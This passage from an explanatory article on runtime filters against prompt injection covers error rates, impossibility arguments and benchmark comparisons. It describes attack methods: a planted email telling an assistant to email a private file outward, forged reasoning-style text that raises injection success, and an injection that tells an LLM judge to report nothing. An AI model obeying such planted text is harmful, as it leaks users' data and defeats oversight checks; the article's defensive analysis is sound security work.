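# Runtime Filters Against Prompt Injection: Their Completeness and the Role of Ongoing Adversarial Testing

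## How untrusted text takes control of an AI application, and where filters stand

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it. Developers turn such a model into an application by writing instructions in ordinary language and placing them before the material it should work on, such as a customer's question, a web page or a mailbox. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted party makes the model follow that party's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The independent developer Willison (2022) named the attack in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. Willison pointed out that this was a security hole in any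 product that pastes strangers' text into a prompt.

Many developers defend their applications with runtime filters, which inspect inputs, outputs or proposed actions while the application runs and block some of them. What a filter can catch depends on where it sits in the application and how much context it has there.

### One email on its way through an assistant

A hypothetical email assistant can read its user's inbox, search her private files and send mail in her name. Its developer has written a page of instructions describing its job, its tools and the format for requesting them. The user asks it to summarize her new mail and reply to anything urgent. The application fetches the new messages, including one from a stranger that opens like a supplier's question about an invoice. Further down, the stranger asks the assistant to find a certain private document and email it to an outside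 address.

The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text, with role tags that mark each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. It then converts the text, including the tags, into a single sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model computes a continuation of that sequence. If the stranger's paragraph works, the continuation is a request, in the agreed format, to search the files for the document. Ordinary program code picks out the request, runs the search and appends the result to the sequence. The model then computes another continuation, which is a request to send an email with the document attached, and the code sends it from the user's own account. The attack succeeds without anyone guessing a password or breaking into a server.

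Greshake, Endres and colleagues described this scenario in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when such assistants were barely on the market. They demonstrated related attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications, and noted that a mail client that both reads and sends email could pass the malicious text on to the next mailbox, like a computer worm.

Only the role tags mark the stranger's email as material to read rather than instructions to follow. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well a model's internal activations preserve that distinction. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tags' effect. They then ran the probe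 on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that writing style had the same effect as a tag and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text.

The trace is also related to what the model does next. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. Most models still resist plain injections. When Ye and colleagues hid one in a web page and tried each attack once, it succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one (gpt-oss-20b, 26%). Adding forged text in the style of the model's reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. They conclude that the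 models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on these particular attacks, but a defence that relies on familiarity is weakest against an attack nobody has tried before. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having but are not a hard security boundary.

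### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker writes into the application's own input. Willison recorded a case from September 2022 in which a recruitment startup's Twitter bot used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to post things its owners would never have approved. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, and never needs to use the application. The stranger's message to the email assistant is an indirect injection, and its victim is a user who typed nothing unusual.

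A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules. Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling this "prompt injection". His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text. Official usage is looser, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) groups jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks" because the attacker in both is the system's main user.

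A jailbreak is usually a request for something the developer has forbidden outright, so a filter can look for the forbidden content. An injection may be a request for something the application is meant to do, such as forwarding a file in an email assistant, and it is then an attack only because of who makes it.

### Why SQL injection has a repair

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates back to the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, an attacker can include punctuation that ends the data early, and the database executes the rest of the input as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a query with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database has already fixed which parts are commands,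 so it treats the input only as data. Willison (2025) counts this as 100% protection, and cites it against people who defend a 99% mitigation for prompt injection by arguing that no security fix is ever complete.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that operating systems mark regions of memory as either writable or executable, so that data an attacker inserts will not run as code. It adds that language models have no widely adopted equivalent.

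Putting instructions and data in separate fields does not help against prompt injection if the model combines them into one sequence, where any earlier token can influence any later one. In 2022 Willison wished for a parameterised prompt, with one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023 he thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that combine instructions and data this way.

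It is also hard to define what the repair should separate. SQL's grammar determines what counts as a command, but emails have no such grammar, and the user may want the assistant to act on what an email says, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists a precise definition of separating instructions from data among the open research questions. It also warns that separation would not be enough, because false data can do harm without containing any instructions. For example, if the stranger's email gives a wrong address for the user's accountant, the assistant could send the user's tax papers to the stranger while doing exactly what the user asked.

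### The inherently confusable deputy

The most prominent official argument against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection came in December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. He instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with less authority than a program gets the program to misuse its authority.

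The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's short 1988 paper about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it collected usage statistics and where the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to state whose authority it was using for each write. His solution was the capability, an object that both designates a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output.

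The email assistant is also a confused deputy: it uses the user's authority over her files and mail account to serve the stranger's purpose. Hardy's compiler could be fixed because it had separate routines for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. A language model has no separate routines for the user's request and the stranger's email; both feed into every token it produces. David C therefore calls it "inherently confusable" and recommends managing the risk, which will remain. Developers should assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do. They should limit the system's actions with deterministic controls, which ordinary code or permissions enforce without depending on a model's judgement. One such control is to lower the assistant's privileges while it handles strangers' mail. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining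 risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

The claim that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data is well supported, and the probe experiments also point that way. The claim that no future model will enforce one is a forecast, and David C words it as one, writing that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. The advice holds even if the forecast is wrong, because people are deploying assistants now. He worries about a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when websites adopted databases long before they adopted the fix. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a news report on the post, names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among those that lost data to SQL injection.

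### Where the filters stand

Filters can be placed at several points on the email's path, both before and after the model, and their weaknesses depend on their position. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) was glad that Meta's advice to developers treats filters as too unreliable to depend on.

A pattern filter checks incoming text and blocks anything that matches fixed words, expressions or rules. It adds negligible delay, but it checks only the characters of the email, so it cannot account for what a sentence means or what the user asked for. David C warns specifically about this approach because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack", and a deny-list, a list of known bad phrases, contains only those somebody has already written down. Hardy had rejected the same kind of fix for his compiler. He wrote that making it refuse the name of the billing file would not be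 enough, because that was not the only sensitive file. A deny-list also blocks harmless text, such as a security newsletter that quotes a known attack to warn about it.

A classifier filter works at the same point but uses a trained model to score the text as attack or harmless. It can catch reworded attacks if they resemble those in its training data. It has to run a model, usually a small one, on every incoming email, and long emails may need several runs. The classifier usually receives the email without the user's request, so a line asking for the contract to go to the accountant gets the same score whether it comes from the user's business partner or from a thief.

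A second language model used as a judge can consider more context. The developer can give it the user's request along with the email and ask whether the email is meant to redirect the assistant. The delay is much longer, roughly that of another model call, and longer still if the judge writes out its reasoning first. The judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the stranger's text is part of its prompt too. In an early demonstration by Marco Buono, which Willison reproduced, the injection included a message for the detector, which then reported that no injection had taken place.

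An output check can inspect what the model wrote, where signs of an attack may be obvious, such as a password or a link to an unknown site. The check cannot determine why the model wrote the text, and it is poorly suited to detecting false statements. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injection can make a model summarise a document wrongly. A check without access to the document cannot distinguish that summary from an accurate one. An output check also has to hold text back until there is enough to judge, so the user no longer gets the answer word by word as the model produces it.

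The action check comes last, between the model's request and the code that would carry it out, so it can examine the specific action, such as sending a particular document to a particular address. The developer can write the check as plain code, for example a rule that attachments go only to people in the user's address book. This makes it a deterministic control and adds almost no overhead. Alternatively, a model can judge whether the action fits the user's request, but this adds a model call for every action in a task that may take dozens. Neither version stops an attack that needs no action, such as the false summary, and a rule about addresses doesn't help once a false address is in the address book. Still, this filter is the closest to the NCSC's advice, because the plain-code version does not have to recognise an attack. Recording refusals is also useful because, as David C notes, an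 attacker will probably need several tries, and failed tool calls can reveal the early ones.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

The terms for a filter's results come from medical tests and radar, where "positive" means the alarm went off. A true positive is an attack that the filter blocks, and a false positive is a harmless input that it blocks. A true negative is a harmless input that gets through, and a false negative, or miss, is an attack that gets through. The miss rate is the share of attacks that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks.

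An attack can still fail after a filter misses it. The model may ignore the injected text, or a check on the model's actions may block the email it tries to send. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what he wanted from the whole system, is therefore a separate figure from any one filter's miss rate.

A classifier filter gives each input a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless emails reach the assistant. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter blocks 90 of the attacks and 20 of the harmless emails, a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The user complains that emails are missing from her summary, so the developer raises the threshold to 0.8. The same classifier now blocks only 4 harmless emails but misses 25 attacks.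 Lowering the threshold to zero would block every attack, but also every harmless email. Pattern filters have no score, but adding or deleting rules has a similar effect, as does making a judge's instructions stricter or more lenient.

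## What a complete filter would be, and whether one can exist

A filter is complete for a stated kind of attack if it misses no attack of that kind. The classifier filter is complete when its threshold is zero, but only because it blocks everything, which leaves the assistant with nothing to summarise. A claim of completeness therefore means little unless the developer also limits how much harmless input the filter may block.

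Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a filter "sound" if it blocks everything forbidden, "permissive" if it passes everything permitted, and "exact" if it does both. Their "sound" means "complete" as just defined. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses "complete" for a filter that blocks only attacks, which is almost the opposite, so it is worth checking how each paper defines the word.

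Blocking more isn't automatically safer, either. Amer and colleagues point out that the withheld material may include a warning the user needs. For example, a filter might block a bank's email saying that a supplier's account details look fraudulent, because the email mentions payments and asks for urgent action. Most false positives are more trivial. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a case where a user asks an assistant to copy the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies from a recipe file to her grocery list, and the filter removes harmless text from the file. Recipes are full of commands that aren't attacks, such as to preheat the oven.

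### The same sentence from two senders

The sentence "forward the invoice to accounts" is an ordinary task if the account holder types it, but an injection if a stranger writes it under a forged invoice. The injection is quite effective because the accounts department receives the invoice from a colleague's own address and may assume she has approved it.

A filter that receives only the text has to treat the two cases alike. If it passes the sentence, it misses the stranger's attack, and if it blocks the sentence, it stops the account holder from using her own assistant. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a filter that blocks the sentence with probability p misses the attack with probability 1 − p and blocks the harmless request with probability p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A larger model or more training data doesn't help either, because the information that separates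 the two cases is not in the input.

This argument doesn't depend on a theorem about computation, but it covers only sentences that occur both as users' requests and as injected instructions. A demand to send all the user's passwords to an unknown address hardly ever comes from the user, so a filter can block it while stopping almost no legitimate requests. The argument therefore gives no error rate for email in general. But attackers choose their wording, and when an assistant's job is to forward files, an attacker can ask for much of what he wants in words its user might have typed.

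This means nobody can compile a list of texts that are injections in every context. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which tests filters for web-browsing agents, instructs the filter to count text on a page as an attack only if acting on it would pull the agent away from what the user asked for. Under these instructions, a button labelled "Add to cart" doesn't count by itself.

### What knowing the sender repairs

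The obvious fix is to give the filter the source as well as the text. The account holder's sentence and the stranger's sentence are then different inputs, so the filter can pass one and block the other. This solves the invoice example if ordinary code attaches the source label and the label is correct.

A rule to ignore every request from outsiders would be complete against their injections, but it would also make the assistant much less useful, because the user wants the assistant to act on some of what other people write. For example, a genuine supplier may ask her to forward an invoice to accounts, and she would be glad if the assistant did it.

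The developer could instead keep a list of trusted senders. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect prompt injections, warns that content labelled as trusted can still be harmful, and that the label does not authorise every instruction in it. An attacker who takes over a trusted source escapes the restrictions on untrusted ones. Labels can also be too coarse. If the user forwards a stranger's email to herself with a note on top, the message comes from her even though the stranger wrote most of it.

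Suppose the filter receives the text, the sender and the user's request. On Monday the supplier sends a real invoice. On Tuesday a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox sends the same message, with an invoice that differs only in the bank account number. Nothing in Tuesday's email reveals whose account it is, so the filter can't tell the thief from a supplier who has changed banks. A filter can judge two cases correctly when they need different verdicts only if its input differs between them in a way that bears on the verdict. Extra information distinguishes some pairs of cases but not others. To distinguish the thief from a supplier who has changed banks, somebody would have to telephone the supplier.

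### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a complete filter?

The identical-text argument concerns what a filter receives, but other researchers have looked for limits on what any filter could compute, however much information it received. The most ambitious claim comes from Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, who released *Robust AI Security and Alignment* as a preprint in December 2025. When NIST announced the published version in June 2026, it described the work as a mathematical proof and quoted his conclusion that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

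Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev adapts a later version by Gregory Chaitin. He starts with a policy, which blocks some prompts and lets others through. He then adds a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His Theorem 2 is that, for any checker, there is some true statement about the prompts the policy blocks that has no proof the checker will accept. Theorem 3 is the same claim for real systems, where the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) makes the number of possible prompts finite. From Theorem 2 he infers that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

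Whether that inference holds depends on which true statement the checker cannot verify. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt" as an example of a statement a checker might handle, but the proof uses "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which is about how far the prompt can be compressed. A very short program can print the same word a million times, while a text with no pattern needs a program about as long as the text itself.

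Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting harmless words in front of it. So there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no program of n bits or fewer prints. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of this for some prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. That program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits when n is a million. For large n the program is therefore much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of n bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so for large n the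 checker never accepts such a proof.

This is a standard argument about program lengths, but it has no bearing on whether attacks get through. A filter can block a prompt without establishing the length of the shortest program that prints it. The policy also already blocks the prompts in the proof, since Vassilev defines them as those the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The search program has to pick out exactly those prompts, so the proof assumes that a computer can recognise them.

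A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule, so Theorem 2 applies to it, and there are prompts whose incompressibility no checker can verify. Yet no prompt gets past this filter, so the theorem can't imply that every filter can be evaded. None of Vassilev's premises requires the policy to let harmless prompts through, even if he has only useful filters in mind. Even a proof that some attacks can never be recognised as attacks would not show that every filter can be evaded, because a filter could block any prompt it did not recognise as harmless. Such a filter would produce false positives, which the theorem does not cover.

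Theorem 3 has a further problem if the number of possible prompts is finite. A table with the right verdict for each prompt then exists mathematically, and a filter that looks up verdicts in it is exact for any policy that depends only on the prompt. Nobody could build this table, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens. Vassilev rightly observes that no organisation could test all the prompts that fit in a modern context window, but that is a limit on resources. In one case of his proof, every blocked prompt is the output of some short program, so the statement about length is false and the checker is right not to accept it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires the statement to be true.

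The preprint also contains an informal argument that language offers limitless ways to hide an intention, while the number of rules is finite. This is more persuasive, though a finite set of rules can cover infinitely many texts. A filter that blocks every email containing the word "invoice" needs only one short rule to catch infinitely many emails, and it makes no errors if the policy forbids only that word. But no rule that simple catches all attacks and nothing else. NIST's headline may well be true of every text filter worth using, and the identical-text argument is one reason to think so, but the preprint's proof doesn't establish it.

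Vassilev's article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. Its abstract drops the preprint's reference to Gödel but still claims information-theoretic limits on robustness. There seems to be no published reply yet. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep searching for new attacks and updating the guardrails, makes sense without the proof.

### Proofs that require harmless prompts to get through

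Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out blocking everything. They also require it to run much faster than the model, as small classifier filters do. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that opening it requires a long, fixed amount of computation. If a harmful request is sealed in such a puzzle and the resulting prompt looks innocent, the model has time to open the puzzle but a fast filter does not.

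The theorem depends on the existence of such puzzles, which cryptographers commonly assume but have not proved. It also depends on a model that Ball and colleagues specially constructed to find the puzzles, solve them and carry out the instructions inside. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They have shown that no fast filter can protect some possible models, but whether any deployed assistant resembles those models is an empirical question. Even if the theorem doesn't apply to a deployed assistant, the assistant may still work out a meaning that a much smaller filter in front of it cannot.

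In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They give each prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. A defence is continuous if very similar prompts get very similar rewrites, preserves utility if it leaves safe prompts unchanged, and is complete if every prompt is safe after rewriting. They prove that no defence has all three properties if the danger score is also continuous, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and the prompts form a connected space (roughly, one without gaps).

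Suppose, for example, that each prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, its position is its danger score, and only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, so 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 stay where they are. If the defence is continuous, 0.5 must also stay where it is, because a continuous function cannot move 0.5 while leaving every point just below it in place. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

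So far the failure is confined to prompts exactly on the border, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that it is harmless if the model responds benignly there, for example with a polite refusal. To show that a whole region stays unsafe, they must also assume that the danger score rises beyond the border faster than the defence can lower it.

A filter that may refuse input doesn't meet the theorem's premises, because refusal makes it discontinuous. If the threshold is 0.5, a prompt scoring 0.499 passes unchanged and one scoring 0.5 is blocked. One of the paper's own counterexamples works almost the same way. It leaves every point below 0.5 unchanged and sends all the others to 0, so it is complete and preserves utility but is not continuous. The paper's statement of scope accordingly excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers and systems that may reject input, although its introduction lists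 classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure it studies. The theorem therefore applies to defences that smoothly rewrite prompts, not to pattern filters or classifiers that block them.

The premise that the space of prompts has no gaps is also doubtful, because real prompts are sequences of whole tokens and nothing lies between two prompts that differ in one token. Bhatt and colleagues respond that the scores on any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous score on a space without gaps. That is correct, but the border point guaranteed by the theorem may then fall between real prompts, and an attacker cannot send it. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete defence that preserves utility must turn at least two different inputs into the same output. A blocking filter does this routinely, because it gives every blocked email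 the same refusal. Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe this loss of information as how the defence works.

Their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fits this reading. They placed prompts on a grid by how indirect each was and how much authority it claimed, and 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. After a smooth defence, 68 cells were unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. A defence that could jump up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells. Bhatt and colleagues also verified their theorems with Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. That is a good reason to trust the deductions, but it cannot show that a particular filter satisfies the premises.

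### Judging a program before it runs

Suppose the developer also lets the assistant write small programs, perhaps to sort a year's invoices, and a filter has to decide from the code whether each program may run. Classical limits on computation apply directly to this decision. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a rule that a program must never perform a certain operation, and finds that identifying programs that break the rule differs from certifying programs that obey it.

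Watching a program can confirm a violation, because a program that ever performs the forbidden operation does so after a finite number of steps, and the record of those steps is proof. A thousand steps without a violation do not prove compliance, however, because the program may still perform the operation at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that no other finite evidence can establish compliance for every compliant program. For example, a program might first carry out a long calculation and perform the forbidden operation only if the calculation ends. This program is compliant exactly when the calculation never ends. A method that certified every compliant program, and no others, would therefore identify every calculation that never ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in his work on the halting problem.

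One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps without a violation, but certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture. Two other rules are even harder to check. One requires that a program's published output not depend on a secret, and the other that the program eventually answer every request. For either rule, no method can confirm all violations or all cases of compliance.

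The impossibility result holds only if the programs are written in a language that can express any computation, they have no time limit, and the filter bases each verdict on evidence that a machine can check. A time limit removes the impossibility, since the filter can run the program in isolation for the whole period, but filtering can still be slow. A program can run the filter on its own code and then do the opposite of what the filter predicted, so any filter that is always right must sometimes take about as long as the program would.

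Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs. Only about 1.6% broke the rule, typically within the first six steps, and watching for 128 steps caught every violation among the programs whose behaviour he could determine. These results offer little reassurance against attackers, because the difficult programs are the ones people write to be difficult.

Amer and colleagues prove a more general result about filters on a model's output. If the model can produce any text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every text whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* reaches a similar conclusion about filters placed between a model and the computer that runs its code.

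These results do not apply to the question of whether an email will mislead the assistant. The proof by Amer and colleagues assumes an ideal recipient who executes every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they state that an agent reading documents is not such a recipient. A filter that makes infinitely many errors can also have a tiny error rate. They show that for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that misses nothing and wrongly blocks, for example, less than 1% of outputs. It uses a finite list of texts that together make up more than 99% of use, passes the permitted texts on that list and blocks everything else.

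Such a filter exists in theory, but somebody would have to judge every text on the list, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm could do that for every possible list. Nearly every email is new, so a list covering email would have to be impossibly long. The construction also assumes that a text is either always permitted or always forbidden, which isn't true of the sentence about the invoice.

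### Exact rules about actions

A complete filter is more feasible if it waits until the program is about to act. Amer and colleagues compare predicting from a program's text whether it will perform a harmful action, which no filter can always do, with stopping the program when it is about to perform one. The second task is easy if the developer has listed the harmful actions in advance and the filter can observe and stop every action. The filter compares each action with the list before it happens, so it stops every listed action and never stops a program that avoids them.

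For the email assistant, such a rule might be "no mail to addresses outside this list". This extends the address-book check from attachments to all mail and to every recipient, including those in the copy fields. Relative to this rule, the filter is complete and has no false positives. The wording of the stranger's email makes no difference, because the check doesn't process that email.

The guarantee holds only if the assistant cannot add names to the list and every message goes through the check, including any sent by a program the assistant has written. The rule also covers only mail, so information can still leave if the assistant can open web addresses or write to a shared folder.

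Choosing the list is a matter of judgement. In Pérez-Acle's framing, a gatekeeper needs a checkable set that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can allow or refuse any case in between, so it need not classify every case correctly. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. This approach can exclude many acceptable cases. In Pérez-Acle's tests on very small machine models, admitting only those with no forbidden operation anywhere in them let in 71.9% of the compliant models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For the assistant, the corresponding drawback is that a reply to a new customer doesn't go out until somebody adds the address.

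The rule prevents very little of the harm that emails to listed addresses can do. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in his work is "a specified event, not a model of harm", and the same is true of an email to an unlisted address. The accounts department is on the list, so the rule permits the email that brings it the stranger's forged invoice. The rule also permits sending a salary file to a listed colleague who should not see it. If the developer also forbids harmful messages to listed addresses, the filter has to judge content again. Amer and colleagues prove that when the forbidden action is the delivery of a forbidden text, monitoring actions does not avoid the problem of an undecidable policy. Cutting the list down to the user's own address would stop both the invoice and the salary file, but the assistant could then no longer reply to anyone else.

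## Why filters miss attacks, and what their error rates mean in use

Unlike a rule that allows mail only to listed addresses, pattern filters, classifiers and judges have to interpret an email, at least roughly, and they sometimes miss attacks or flag harmless emails. Their error rates vary a great deal from test to test. Even an accurate error rate is of little use to a developer until she combines it with the number of attacks and harmless emails the filter will process.

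### Rules that match words

A pattern filter covers the wordings its author thought of. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports that the open-source filter prompt-shield, with only its pattern rules switched on, caught 63% of 8,276 attacks from three published collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly tell the model to disregard its instructions and about 99% of those that ask for private data, but only about 37% of the indirect injections that read like a normal request. Open overrides draw on a small vocabulary, and the data-theft attacks in these collections contain conspicuous items such as account identifiers, but a polite request to do one more task contains nothing comparable for a rule to match. The same rules had a false-positive rate of 31.8% on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for AI agents in which routine administrative requests use much the same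 words as attacks.

A more cautious set of rules can do worse. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote keyword rules for four kinds of attack before they began testing. The rules blocked no harmless prompts in the main test, but they caught only 3.5% of the attacks. On a separate set of harmless prompts about security and AI, they blocked 22.9%. The filter was therefore several times more likely to block one of these prompts than an attack.

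Pattern rules are still useful because many attackers copy each other. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a survey of injections on real web pages, found that most came from a fairly small set of recurring templates, alongside many rare variants. A few rules can remove the copies, but they are much less likely to stop an attacker who writes an email for one particular company.

### Building a classifier filter

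A classifier filter usually starts as a small language model already trained on general text. The developer gives it a new final layer that produces a score, and trains it further on examples labelled "attack" or "harmless". Shire and Kim did this with DeBERTa-v3, which many downloadable filters are built on. They assembled 35,000 prompts, slightly more than half of them attacks, from public datasets and machine-written paraphrases. They kept all paraphrases of one original in the same part of the data, so that the test would not contain near-copies of the training examples.

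Training used 27,093 of the prompts. The network scored a small batch, the training program compared the scores with the labels, and it adjusted the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It went through the data three times. Shire and Kim then used another 3,989 prompts to choose the threshold. They tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1, a measure that combines recall R (the share of attacks caught, or 1 minus the miss rate) with precision P (the share of blocked inputs that really are attacks):

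F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained the same classifier five times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and got thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. The five filters performed about equally well, since F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds. But a score of 0.9 from such a filter doesn't mean a 90% chance of an attack. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier research showing that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and warn that a filter may score attacks higher than harmless prompts on average and still leave many attacks below a strict threshold.

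A developer can instead set the threshold by the false alarm rate she will accept. For a rate of 1%, she runs the filter on her application's normal traffic and picks the score that only 1% of it exceeds. This requires no examples of attacks, but the traffic should come from her own application. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained a simple word-counting filter on some simulated applications and tested it on others. It flagged 38% of the attacks that had fooled the assistant when the threshold came from the applications it was trained on, and 87% when the threshold was set on the new application's traffic.

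### What the training examples teach

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless text in its training data, and that may have little to do with attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets. He measured the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.996 when the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, and 0.912 when he left the test dataset out of training entirely. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, so a classifier could label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a text's dataset 96.6% of the time.

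Kale and Vishwanath found a similar shortcut in AgentDojo, a test in which an AI agent works in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications with injections planted in the data. They built a baseline that used none of the words in the text, only seven numbers such as how many messages had passed and how long the latest one was. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, patterns that real attackers have no reason to imitate.

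The effect on available filters is large. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen of them on AgentDojo, on BIPIA (attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions) and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. τ-bench has no injections, so Liu added some to product names. To obtain text that was certainly harmless, Liu replayed each task's correct tool calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned.

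The miss rates below are for a threshold that blocks 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. The false-positive rates are for each filter's default threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Misses, AgentDojo | Misses, τ-bench | Misses, BIPIA | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, 86M) | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
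| ProtectAI v2 | 99.5% | 89.9% | 99.3% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Prismor | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 79.9% | 4.8% | 42.8% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 26.2% | 9.2% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

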